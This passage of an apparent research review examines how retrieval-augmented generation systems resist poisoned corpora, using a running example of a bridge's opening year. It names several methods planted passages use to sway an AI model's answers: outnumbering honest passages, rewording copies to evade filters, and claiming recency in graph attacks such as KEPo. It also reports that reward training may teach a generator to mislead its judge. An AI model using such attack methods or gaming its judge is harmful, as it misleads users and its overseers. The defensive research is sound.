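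Averaging vectors also makes answers harder to audit, because the generator has no text to quote. A variant gives the generator the text of the three chosen passages, so it can quote them. When one of eight passages was a *PoisonedRAG* text, the attack on Mistral-7B succeeded on 4% to 11% of questions with this variant and 1% to 3% with averaging.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement in the internal states of a separate model, the encoder. The software feeds the encoder the question alone, then the question with each passage, and records the shift each passage causes in its internal state. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds a central point that a minority of outliers cannot move far, drops the passages furthest from that point, and gives the generator at most half of the retrieved passages. With one poisoned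 passage in ten, attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions. With four in ten, the attacker's answer was more common than the right one.

Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every planted passage if honest ones are in the majority and planted ones produce clearly different shifts. RobustRAG's certificate covers any text an attacker could write, whereas this one covers only texts that stand apart in the encoder. It also needs the honest passages to be very alike. Let *D* be the largest distance between two honest shifts and *r* the length of their average. With *k*′ planted passages out of *k*, the proof requires

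r > kD / (k − 2k′)

After the subtraction, the shifts sum to zero, so with one planted passage in ten, *r* is one-ninth the length of the planted shift. *D* must then be less than 0.8/9, or about 9%, of that length. Ten web pages on the same question will often differ by more than this.

Quan and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew the algorithm but could not query the encoder. These raised the success rate only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. But the default encoder, BGE-M3, is public, so an attacker who correctly guesses that the system uses it can test texts against it. They leave defence against an attacker with access to the encoder as an open problem.

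All four designs can discard honest evidence, which may lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking. The ranges below cover the models and short-answer test sets in each design's main results:

| Design | What it assumes | Change in accuracy without an attack | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Useful honest passages outnumber planted ones | −9 to +3 points | Biography score falls from 78 to 65 with keywords, or 71 with token probabilities |
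| ReliabilityRAG | At most a fifth of passages are planted, and NLI detects most of their contradictions | −1 to +9 points | Biography score changes by −1 to +4 points |
| PRA-RAG | More than half of all groups are clean and lie apart from poisoned ones | −14 to −1 points | Tested on short answers only |
| RAGSentinel | Under half of passages are planted, and they stand apart in the encoder | −15 to 0 points | Tested on short answers only |

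The tests used different models, attacks and numbers of passages, so the rows can't be used to rank the designs. The accuracy a design loses when there is no attack also varies between tests. When Shen and colleagues reran RobustRAG's keyword version with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, its accuracy without an attack was 46.4%, compared with 56.2% for ordinary RAG.

### The Arlen Bridge put to a vote

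The honest-majority assumption happens to hold in the third Arlen case, so a plain vote gives the correct answer, 1931, by 7 to 3. The operator cannot be sure of this from the vote alone. With a lead of four, one replaced passage could not have changed the outcome, but three could have. For all the operator knows, three of the seven passages that give 1931 are planted.

In the second case, the four websites that copied one mistake outnumber the two archives, so a consistency graph keeps the websites and drops the archives. Methods that look for a tight cluster of vectors may favour the copies even more, since near-identical texts have near-identical vectors. The count treats the four copies as independent sources, and none of these designs checks where the websites got the year.

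The fourth case, a data void, is worse because the attacker controls every page on the subject. If there are five pages, the vote is 5 to 0 for 1947. An operator who assumes at most two planted passages would wrongly conclude that no attack could have changed the answer, when the vote shows only that the attacker's pages agree with each other.

How often real questions resemble the third case depends on how many passages address the question. Xiang and colleagues point out that the useful honest passages must outnumber the planted ones, and that irrelevant passages do not help. Zhang and colleagues found that the top five passages often include fewer than three useful ones. If two honest passages give the answer and the other three are irrelevant, one planted passage that replaces an irrelevant one loses the vote 2 to 1. If it replaces a useful one, the vote is tied. Retrieving more passages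 can help, but in RobustRAG's tests the gains became small beyond ten passages because lower-ranked ones added little relevant information.

### When honest sources disagree

The bridge opened in one year, so at least one of two conflicting dates must be wrong. On many other questions, sources can differ without any being wrong. Li, Padman and Krishnan studied this in the handbooks that US transplant centres give their patients (*Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, 2026). They collected 102 handbooks from 23 centres and 1,115 questions that patients had asked online. A language model then answered each question from each relevant handbook separately. RobustRAG's isolation step works the same way, but is meant to settle disagreements.

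A second language-model step then compared the answers in pairs, using five labels:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | One handbook has no section on diet |
| Consistent | Both advise against grapefruit because of a drug interaction |
| Complementary | One lists side effects, and the other also explains how to manage them |
| Divergent | One recommends exercise from six weeks after the transplant, the other from eight to twelve |
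| Contradictory | One allows living donors with an incompatible blood group, the other does not |

Of 5.7 million pairs, 79% were classed as absent because at least one handbook did not address the question. There were fewer than 100 outright contradictions among the 1.2 million pairs in which both handbooks gave an answer, since the 40 that people checked were reported as 46% of the total. Differences like the one over exercise are harder to classify. On pairs where two human annotators agreed, the judge matched their label 88% of the time, and most of its errors were on the boundary of the "complementary" label. The annotators agreed with each other on only 73% of the pairs. An NLI model has much the same difficulty deciding whether "six weeks" contradicts "eight to twelve weeks".

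Voting is unsuitable for these differences. If 15 handbooks recommend waiting three months before travelling abroad and seven recommend six months, a majority rule tells every patient three months, including those whose own centre recommends six. In a consistency graph, the seven look suspicious because they are in the minority. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty for systems that draw on several hospitals. A cancer centre and a general hospital treat different patients, so their records will differ even if both are honest, and simple comparison works less well.

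Before counting answers, a system therefore needs to check whether they apply to the same place, period and group of people. For the transplant patient, it should give the recommendation of the patient's own centre, name the centre, and mention that others differ. If the centre is unknown, the system should ask, or give the range with the source of each figure. For the bridge, it can give both the majority and minority answers: "1931, according to seven pages; three others give 1947." Reporting the split would help even in the second Arlen case, since a reader who sees that two archives disagree with four travel sites may well trust the archives.

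Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, automate part of this decision. A small language model scores how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer, and software turns the scores into shares of belief and uncertainty. Suppose one passage puts 80% of its belief on 1931 and leaves 20% uncertain, and another does the same for 1947. Dempster's rule, a classical way to combine such evidence, discards the part where the two conflict and rescales the rest. EvidentialRAG can count some or all of the conflict as uncertainty instead. With all of it counted, the results are:

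| Two passages | Share in conflict | Uncertainty by Dempster's rule | Uncertainty with conflict kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 1931 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| One gives 1931, the other 1947 | 64% | 11% | 68% |

Combining two directly contradictory passages by Dempster's rule leaves the system less uncertain than either passage did alone. If the calculation keeps the conflict, uncertainty rises to 68%, and the software uses that figure to decide whether to answer directly, explain the disagreement or decline to answer. On a set of ambiguous questions, the system handled only 51% of conflicts correctly, though this was better than the 35% for an earlier method that checks the quality of retrieval. The estimated rate of unsupported answers fell from 45% to 35%. The scores also come from a language model that reads the attacker's text.

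Declining to answer when passages disagree gives an attacker a second way to succeed. Three planted passages out of ten cannot win a majority vote, but they can create enough conflict to make the system withhold a correct answer. That may be all an attacker needs to hide a product recall or a safety warning. Explaining the disagreement is safer in such cases, because the reader still sees the warning and the pages that dispute it.

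## Whether the agreeing sources are independent

In the second Arlen case, a vote favours 1947 because it counts four copies of one mistaken entry as four sources. To count only independent sources, a system has to find out where the year on each page came from.

An evidence root is the original observation, dataset or report that a source's support for a claim comes from. The four websites share one root, while each archive has its own. False corroboration is agreement among sources that all have the same root. The shared claim may still be true, but four websites that copied the same entry add little evidence for it, even if the entry is correct.

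*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives working rules for tracing roots. Two newspapers that print the same press release share a root, and so do two pages that draw on the same dataset. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses have separate roots, even if they cover the same event. A page that says "several outlets report" adds no root of its own. The root also depends on the claim. A travel blogger who measured the Arlen Bridge but took its opening year from a guidebook is an original source only for its length.

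### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers of testimony have studied when agreement among witnesses confirms what they say. Olsson (2002) and Bovens and Hartmann (2002) treat this as a question of probability and apply their analysis to repeated instrument readings as well as to people. The basic reasoning is that independent witnesses have little reason to make the same mistake, so the truth is the most likely explanation of their agreement. If one witness got the story from another, the two would agree whether or not it was true.

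The same assumption underlies the case for majority votes. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. In Dietrich and List's (2004) model, jurors see a shared body of evidence instead of the facts themselves, and the probability may then not approach 1. If the evidence supports the wrong verdict in one trial out of five, a jury that follows the evidence will be wrong in that trial however many members it has.

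These models take it as known that the jurors share their evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, asks whether anyone could work this out from the reports alone, and proves that in general nobody can. Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and two reports that both give "yes", each with probability *p* of being right. The probability that "yes" is correct is

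p, if the second report copies the first

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), if the reports are independent

With *p* = 0.7, a second report that copies the first leaves the probability that the claim is true at 0.70, while an independent one raises it to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. A rule that uses only the content of the two reports must return the same number in both cases. The best compromise, 0.772, is wrong by about 0.072 either way. This test is generous, because the rule is given the accuracy of each source.

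The gap is larger for questions with many possible answers. Suppose there are eleven possible opening years, all equally likely beforehand, and a source that is wrong is equally likely to give any of the other ten. Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time will rarely give the same wrong year, so their agreement raises the probability that the year is correct to about 98%. If one copied the other, the probability stays at 70%.

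Similarity is still useful despite the theorem. If most near-identical pages on the web are copies, near-identical wording is evidence of copying. But two archives can independently write "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931", and a copyist can reword a claim that it opened in 1947, so no rule based on the text can be right in every case.

### How many sources the copies are worth

An exact copy adds no evidence, but sources that share an origin are not always exact copies. Suppose the only record of the opening is a smudged ledger and several people transcribe it. Comparing their transcriptions helps correct misreadings of the handwriting, but it cannot correct a mistake the clerk made in 1931, because every transcription contains it.

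Bara models both kinds of error for numerical reports. The root's own error has variance σ², and each reader adds a separate error with variance ν². The correlation between two reports' errors is then

ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

and *m* reports from that root contain as much information as

m_eff = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent reports. This is the same formula as for panels of language-model judges, with the same ceiling of 1/ρ.

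In the second Arlen case, the websites copied the entry almost exactly, so we guess that ρ = 0.9. The four websites then count as 4/(1 + 0.9 × 3) = 1.08 sources, against two for the archives, so 1931 has more support. Another 36 copies would raise the 1.08 only to 1.11. The result does not depend much on the guess, since the archives count for more as long as ρ is above one third.

The result depends far more on whether the archives are independent. If both had taken the year from one county register, also with ρ = 0.9, they would count as 2/1.9 = 1.05 sources. Counting sources would then no longer determine the answer, which would depend on whether the register or the mistaken entry is the more trustworthy source.

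The formula is exact only when the errors follow a normal distribution and all have the same variance and correlation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the true values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.875. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36. The formula therefore gives related reports slightly too much weight in this setting, but a plain count overweights them much more.

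*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes building this discount into systems that combine many sources, by grouping those that share an origin and reducing each group's weight. Wu derived the method but did not deploy it. To use it, an operator would need to know which pages share an origin and how strongly their errors correlate, and web pages rarely provide either.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

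Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model of Anthropic's Haiku class. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue from three figures. The figures in each memo were consistent with one another but differed from the true revenue by a random amount, which served as the root's error. Software then combined the estimates and calculated an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

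When the software treated estimates from the same memo as independent, its intervals became far too narrow. They contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one estimate, but only 26.3% of the time with 32. Coverage never fell below 85% with a method that accounted for the shared memo. A second test kept the number of estimates at 16 and raised the number of separate memos from one to 16. Coverage under the assumption of independence rose from 40.0% to 92.7%, matching the method that accounted for shared memos. The low coverage therefore came from treating estimates with a common origin as independent, not from the number of estimates.

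The overconfidence follows largely from arithmetic, but it took an experiment to measure how strongly the model's misreadings of a given memo correlated. The correlation was about 0.72, so reading the memo again mostly reproduced the same mistakes. Once the software allowed for this, its coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%, although Bara chose this correction after seeing the simpler one fail. The correlation implies that, in retrieval systems, several agents running on one model gain little by reading the same page.

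All the memos were synthetic and of one type, and a single small model read them. The correlation could be quite different for a larger model or for ordinary prose.

### Double counting by language models

Unless other software weighs the passages first, the generator's output depends on how much weight the generator itself gives to repetition. Shao and colleagues tested whether models can weigh repetition correctly when given all the relevant information. Each of 2,976 problems had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources with three reports each. The prompt identified the source of every report and explained how strongly the reports depended on each other, so the probability of each answer could be calculated exactly.

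Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability on nearly every problem. Smaller models did much worse. When the three reports from a source were exact copies, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one. Among the open models, Qwen2.5-32B gave them a weight of 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B a weight of 5.5. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability.

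Shao and colleagues tried telling models to use only the earliest report from each source. The effect depended on the model and on whether the reports were copies or independent. With exact copies, the instruction cut Haiku's typical error from about 18 percentage points to 3. With independent reports that shared a source label, it raised the error from about 12 points to 21. Opus and Sol had almost no error before the instruction, but following it gave them an error of about 21 points on the independent reports. Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, explaining that copies add nothing but that further original reports may. It did almost no harm to any of the four proprietary models, but it helped Haiku much less.

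The rule itself is responsible for much of this loss. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) of three rules that ordinary software can apply, calculated from the published figures:

| Rule | Independent reports | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Count the earliest report from each source | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
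| Count the majority view of each source once | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

If an operator knows which reports share a root but not how closely they depend on it, the safest of the three options is to give each root one vote for its majority view. The operator still needs to know the roots, which were given in the prompts but are usually missing from retrieved pages.

With ordinary documents, the effect of repetition seems to depend on whether the passages conflict. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) asked small models questions about fictional events, which the models could not answer from memory. Every document supported the correct answer. Exact copies and paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers, but documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved them by 17% to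 47%. Because the events were fictional, the extra documents could not be separate observations of them, so the models benefited from variety of form alone.

Repetition seems to matter more when passages disagree. Ross and colleagues describe one earlier study in which paraphrases of a single document influenced a model more readily than the same number of different documents. In another, exact repetition from one source influenced models as strongly as real agreement among several sources. The passages in the second Arlen case disagree, so the copied year could influence the generator even if no software counts how many passages agree.

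### Correct answers with one root

Zhao and colleagues measured how common false corroboration is in a working product, Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao. They audited 256 answers that had all passed the service's own check for correctness. The audit put six questions to each answer in order and stopped at the first failure:

| Question | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|
| Does the main claim cite a real page on the subject? | 23 |
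| Do at least two cited pages support it? | 4 |
| Do those pages trace to at least two evidence roots? | 85 |
| If the retrieved pages conflict, does the answer acknowledge it? | 32 |
| Does the answer report the agreement or the disagreement accurately? | 25 |
| Does it give the sources sensible weight? | 2 |
| Passed every question | 85 |

The most common failure was a lack of independence. Of the 256 answers, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that shared one root. Among the 229 answers with at least two supporting pages, the share was 37%. When Zhao and colleagues instead treated pages on different websites as independent, almost every answer passed, so that test would have missed the problem.

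All these answers were correct, so false corroboration is not a sign that an answer is wrong. But a reader reassured by three references may have only one piece of evidence. The sample is small, mostly Chinese, and from a single service. It also excludes wrong answers, where the rate of false corroboration could be higher or lower.

The judge in this scheme is a language model that traces roots by reading the pages. It looks for identical figures or quotations, long runs of matching text, and credits such as "according to the county". A copied page may look independent if its writer dropped the credit and changed the wording, and by Bara's theorem no judge that reads only the text can always detect this. The count of 85 could therefore be too low, though it could also include some independent pages that happened to read alike.

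To test such judges, Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,160 examples by rewriting answers and adding documents to real search results. Of the models they tried without further training, GLM-5.3-Flash did best, giving the right overall verdict on 87% of the examples. A four-billion-parameter model improved from 38% to 84% with training. Every example had to pass a check by a frontier model that read the same text, so the benchmark does not measure how well a judge detects copying that is not evident from the text.

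They then used the four-billion-parameter judge as a reward model to train a generator. The retrieved pages stayed fixed, so the generator could change only what it wrote and cited. A separate frontier judge scored the answers from 1 (failed the first question) to 7 (passed them all), and the average rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 after. But the number of answers that failed on independence also rose, from 123 to 172 out of 512, because far more answers had proper citations and so reached that question. Among the answers that reached it, the failure rate fell from 43% to 35%.

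Such training may teach the generator to present copies as corroboration. If all the support in the retrieved pages comes from one original source, no honest answer can pass the independence question. If an answer passes anyway, either the judge made an error or the answer misled it, for instance by describing four travel sites as separate investigations. Zhao and colleagues propose checking for answers that score higher than any honest answer could, but they do not report the results of that check. Without those results, the rise in the average is weak evidence that the generator handles copies better.

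### One attacker posing as many sources

In computer security, a Sybil attack is when a single participant poses as many. An attacker can do something similar by poisoning a corpus with several passages that appear to be separate sources for a false claim. This breaks the assumption that agreeing sources are independent.

A common defence is to remove near-duplicate passages, on the assumption that lazy attackers reuse text. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested this defence against groups of six planted passages. Some groups contained nearly identical passages, while others supported the same false answer in different words. A filter based on word overlap between passages caught every group of copies and none of the reworded groups.

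Filters that compare meaning do better but also flag honest passages. They flag any pair of passages whose vectors are more similar than a set threshold:

| Similarity threshold | Groups of copies caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on one topic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Ten passages form 45 pairs, so if all ten are honest and on one topic, the filter will wrongly flag about 0.8 pairs per question on average at the middle setting, and more than five at the lowest threshold. This test also used a small language model to vary the wording, whereas an attacker who knew the filter could try to vary whatever it measures.

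Rewording also made the attack more effective once the passages reached the generator. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B the six planted passages with two that supported the right answer and two fillers. It gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were copies and 22.8% when they were reworded. The model may have discounted the copies, but it did not give the right answer more often with them (16.4%, against 19.2% with the reworded passages). Instead, it more often declined to answer or gave a third answer. This comparison covers one model and 500 questions, and the planted passages outnumbered the useful ones three to one. It also fits poorly with the earlier finding that exact repetition sways models as much as real agreement, so how models respond to verbatim copies remains unsettled.

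Bara tested the same weakness by varying wording and origin separately. Four estimates of a company's revenue came either from one memo or from four, and the explanations attached to them were either alike or different in style. Software estimated the number of sources by grouping similar explanations. Changing the style altered its source count by 1.43 on average, while changing the number of memos from one to four altered it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. At every grouping threshold, at least one of the two error rates, for merging separate sources or for splitting a single one, was 85% or higher.

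The test was harsher than real life because other software had written the explanations from fixed templates without looking at the memos, so the text could not contain any trace of its origin. People who copy from each other often leave shared phrases or mistakes. The test shows that similarity can be completely misleading, but it did not measure how often this happens.

Another approach treats close agreement as suspicious. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three passages per question among 50 candidates, from which the system kept the best five. For 52.9% of the questions, all three planted passages were kept and formed a majority, which makes voting defences work poorly. Their filter, CoordGuard, removes a whole group of passages when they are unusually close both to the question and to one another.

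Among questions where at least one planted passage got through, CoordGuard cut the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2% because genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other. The filter removed passages from about 90% of questions not under attack. In a milder setting, which acts only on groups of unusually similar passages, accuracy was 31.5% but a third of the attacks succeeded.

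Li and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and Bara's theorem shows why measuring similarity better will not remove it. In the second Arlen case, such a filter might well remove the four copies and keep the archives. In the third, the seven honest passages could be the ones most similar to one another, and removing them would leave only the attacker's.

### Records of where a claim came from

The text alone cannot show whether sources are independent, so the alternative is to record every source a claim passes through. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) takes this method from Islamic scholarship on hadith, the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. Scholars recorded the full chain of people who had passed on each saying, graded each person, and trusted the chain no more than its weakest member. A second chain could strengthen the case for a saying only if it was independent of the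 first. Raja applies these rules to systems in which several AI agents extract, summarise and combine claims, grading each agent or source as a link in the chain.

In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the software quarantined every claim whose chain included a source with a failing grade. It was less good at assigning the grades from audits. It recovered three out of four grades but missed the source with the most errors, because that source appeared too rarely in the calibration data. A comparison with a simpler system was inconclusive, since the software would approve at most 4.8% of claims. Raja designed the method for cooperating agents and does not address collusion among them.

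These records are most reliable for steps the system carries out itself. If an operator's software gives one web page to five agents, it can record that all five summaries came from that page, and signed receipts can protect the record from later changes. The operator can then count the summaries as one source without having to guess from their wording whether they are independent.

The system's record can show that the travel sites are four separate pages, but it depends on those pages to disclose the entry they copied, and many pages credit nobody. Credits can also be false. Bara points out that if a system gives more weight to independent sources, anyone who wants to influence it has a reason to hide shared origins or invent separate ones. One planted page could cite an engineer's diary as its source for the year 1947, and another could cite an old newspaper, though neither document exists.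 A signature would prove who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the diary is real. The generator is no safeguard either, since Kawada and Kellis note that models can give extra authority to provenance that a source merely claims.

Honest and complete records can still miss a connection. Two datasets may sample the same people, and two archives may both have relied on a register that neither mentions. A less obvious link is the language model. If two agents read different pages but fill a gap with the same date from their training, the model is a shared root that no list of documents includes. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that two sources have no recorded root in common, which would let a journalist show that two informants are separate without naming them. Such a proof would cover only recorded roots, and how to get people to report roots truthfully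 remains an open problem.

An operator can still use what pages state about their sources. If a page credits the guidebook it copied, the credit is probably true, because it reduces the page's influence. A claim to have an independent source increases that influence, so it needs support, such as a scan of the original document or a description of how somebody obtained it. A cautious system would therefore group pages that credit a common origin, and would give pages of unknown origin full weight only if evidence beyond their own statements showed that they were independent.

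In the second Arlen case, this rule would count the websites as about one source and keep both archives, provided the archives can show their own records of the opening. In the fourth case, the data void, the attacker would gain little by planting five pages instead of one, but the rule would not correct the answer because the system has no other pages to use.

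## Consistency with a knowledge graph

In the fourth Arlen case, the data void, the attacker controls every page on the subject, so comparing pages cannot recover the right year. A knowledge graph might recover it if somebody compiled the graph from other sources, because software can then compare the answer with evidence the attacker did not plant. Each link in the graph is a triple of subject, relation and value, such as (Arlen Bridge, opened in, 1931).

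### Curated and extracted graphs

Some knowledge graphs are curated, meaning that people compile them separately from the corpus. Volunteers edit Wikidata, a public graph with more than 100 million items, and specialists maintain graphs for single fields, such as the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT. An attacker who can only plant documents in the corpus cannot write to such a graph.

An extracted graph is built from the corpus itself. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, a language model lists the entities and relations in each passage, and software merges the different mentions of one entity. If a page in the corpus says the Arlen Bridge opened in 1947, the graph will probably contain (Arlen Bridge, opened in, 1947), even if the date is wrong. An answer that matches the graph then matches the corpus, which attribution verification already tests. Extraction makes conflicts easier to find, because two triples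 with the same subject and relation but different values are easy to compare, though it adds no evidence about which value is right.

A curated graph adds evidence only if its editors used different sources from the websites. If they copied 1947 from the same mistaken entry as the four websites, the graph is not independent evidence for that date.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the answer reads "The Arlen Bridge opened to road traffic in 1931." A language model turns the sentence into a triple, (Arlen Bridge, opened in, 1931), with a qualifier for the kind of traffic. Without the qualifier, the claim could seem to contradict a true statement that trams first crossed the bridge in 1934. *Wikontic* (2025) extracts qualifiers such as dates and places, and offers the model only the relations that Wikidata's rules allow between the two entity types. For example, a bridge can have an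 architect but not a birthplace. *TriQua* (2026) describes a checker that compares triples and their qualifiers with a text and lists every component that fails, so a reader can see whether the year or the kind of traffic was wrong.

Next, software has to find the bridge in the graph. The system in *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) searches Wikidata for the exact name and, if that fails, takes the entry whose vector is closest in meaning. Either method can pick the wrong bridge. Suppose another county has a footbridge also called the Arlen Bridge, which opened in 1947. Software that matches the answer to the footbridge will reject the true year and approve the false one. The vector search is also risky when the bridge has no entry, because some entry is always closest. Also comparing the river or the county reduces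 the risk. If two candidates still fit, the software should return no verdict.

The last step is the lookup. Let V(s, r) be the set of values that the graph holds for subject *s* and relation *r*. A claim (s, r, v) is then

supported, if v is in V(s, r)

contradicted, if V(s, r) holds a value other than v, does not hold v, and r allows only one value

absent, in every other case

Suppose the graph has an opening year for the Arlen Bridge and records that it carries a road, but has no length:

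| Claim in the answer | Values in the graph | Can the relation have several values? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | 1931 | No | Supported |
| Opened in 1947 | 1931 | No | Contradicted |
| Carries a tramline | A road | Yes | Absent |
| Is 410 metres long | None | No | Absent |

A bridge can carry both a road and a tramline, so the third claim may be true even though the graph lists only the road. Simple lookups don't distinguish false claims from claims that are merely missing from the graph. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a test of 76 model-written facts about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. The software checked whether Wikidata links two entities by the claimed relation and returned only "yes" or "no". A "no" may well mean that a "born in" claim is wrong, but for "influenced by" it may only mean that no volunteer has added the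 link.

If the graph lacks a triple, software can sometimes infer it. For example, a graph with no opening year for the bridge might record that the bridge opened two years after the Arlen Tunnel and that the tunnel opened in 1929, so software can infer 1931. The Wikidata system described above has to infer missing triples in its tests, because the researchers removed each triple under test, along with its reverse and its equivalents under other names. The system assesses the claim using neighbouring facts, longer chains of links and web search results. Using search results makes the check easier to attack, since an attacker can plant web pages.

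Some conflicts appear only when several facts are combined. *MAGIC* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting passages built from graphs, separates conflicts in a single relation from "multi-hop" conflicts, which involve several connected triples. A claim that the bridge opened before the tunnel gives no year, but it contradicts the bridge's 1931 opening date once software combines it with the tunnel's date.

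### Using a graph to settle conflicts in retrieved text

Most recent methods that use graphs to resolve conflicts extract them from the retrieved passages. Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025), in *TruthfulRAG*, address conflicts between those passages and what the generator learned in training. Their software extracts triples from the passages and links them into paths relevant to the question. For each path *p*, it then measures how much the path changes the generator's uncertainty *H* about its answer:

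ΔH_p = H(answer | question, p) − H(answer | question)

A large increase suggests that the path conflicts with the model's memory. The software keeps the paths whose increase exceeds a threshold, and the generator answers from those. Compared with ordinary RAG, this raised average accuracy over four test sets from 68.6% to 78.8% for GPT-4o-mini, from 68.8% to 78.3% for a Qwen model and from 62.2% to 81.3% for a Mistral model. It beat the best earlier method by only 0.2 to 2.3 points.

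These gains come from following the retrieved text more closely, which is the right policy when the model's memory is out of date but could do harm when an attacker has planted false triples. If the model would answer 1931 from memory, a planted triple that gives 1947 is the kind of path that raises its uncertainty, so the software may select that triple and leave out those that give 1931. The method then removes the protection that the model's own knowledge can give.

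*MultiRAG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with conflicts among the sources themselves, which may be tables, logs or ordinary text. The software converts everything to triples and builds a second graph in which each triple is a point, with a line between any two triples that share an entity. Four sources on one flight's departure time would give four points, all joined. The software scores each group by how similar its values are, then scores the individual triples and drops the unreliable ones. Wu and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions from several domains and two sets that require chains of reasoning, and report gains of more than 10% over other methods on multi-source data. However, the group score is based on agreement between values, so it would favour the four copied triples in the second Arlen case.

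Both methods build their graphs from the retrieved passages, so they never lack an entry for a fact the passages state. In the data void, they can therefore build a consistent graph entirely from the attacker's pages.

### Where graph indexing resists planted text

Although an extracted graph adds no outside evidence, it can get in an attacker's way. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, planted the texts of *PoisonedRAG* in an ordinary RAG system and in GraphRAG, using about 300 questions from each of four subject areas. They then tried GRAGPoison, an attack of their own designed for graphs:

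| Test set | *PoisonedRAG* on ordinary RAG | *PoisonedRAG* on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

The researchers offer two explanations for the lower rates in the middle column. When the extracting model reads a true and a false statement together, it tends to write an accurate description or leave out the false one. GraphRAG also ranks relations higher if their entities have many links, and a newly planted claim has few. These rates count any wrong answer as a successful attack, so they include mistakes the system would have made without one.

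GRAGPoison undermines the assumption that well-connected claims are reliable by adding supporting claims around a false relation. It targets relations that several questions depend on. Each poisoned relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, whereas the older attack needs separate texts for every question. GRAGPoison also presents the false relation as newer than the true one. Removing this claim of recency lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 18 percentage points, more than removing any other element tested.

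Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, build their whole attack on recency. They leave the true fact in place and present the false one as the outcome of later events, which breaks the assumption that the latest version of a fact is the current one. They compared it with three older attacks on four systems. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three test sets:

| System | *PoisonedRAG* | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
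|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

All four attacks do equally well on ordinary RAG, so the differences in the other rows come from the graphs. Local search starts from the entities and relations closest to the question. GraphRAG's global search ranks summaries of whole communities, and a few planted texts can hardly change those summaries. On MuSiQue, even KEPo succeeded on only about 10% of questions under global search. But global search is meant for broad questions about a whole corpus, so an operator cannot use it for everything.

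Resistance also varies with the documents. Under GraphRAG's local search, the GRAGPoison attack succeeded on 80% of MuSiQue questions but only 29% of a set of medical questions. Its designers had measured 76% on different medical questions.

Chen and colleagues tried three standard defences against KEPo on GraphRAG's global search. Rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in documents, and filtering out suspicious commands each lowered the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point. The last two defences target commands, which the planted texts don't contain.

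### Attacks on extraction and on the graph data

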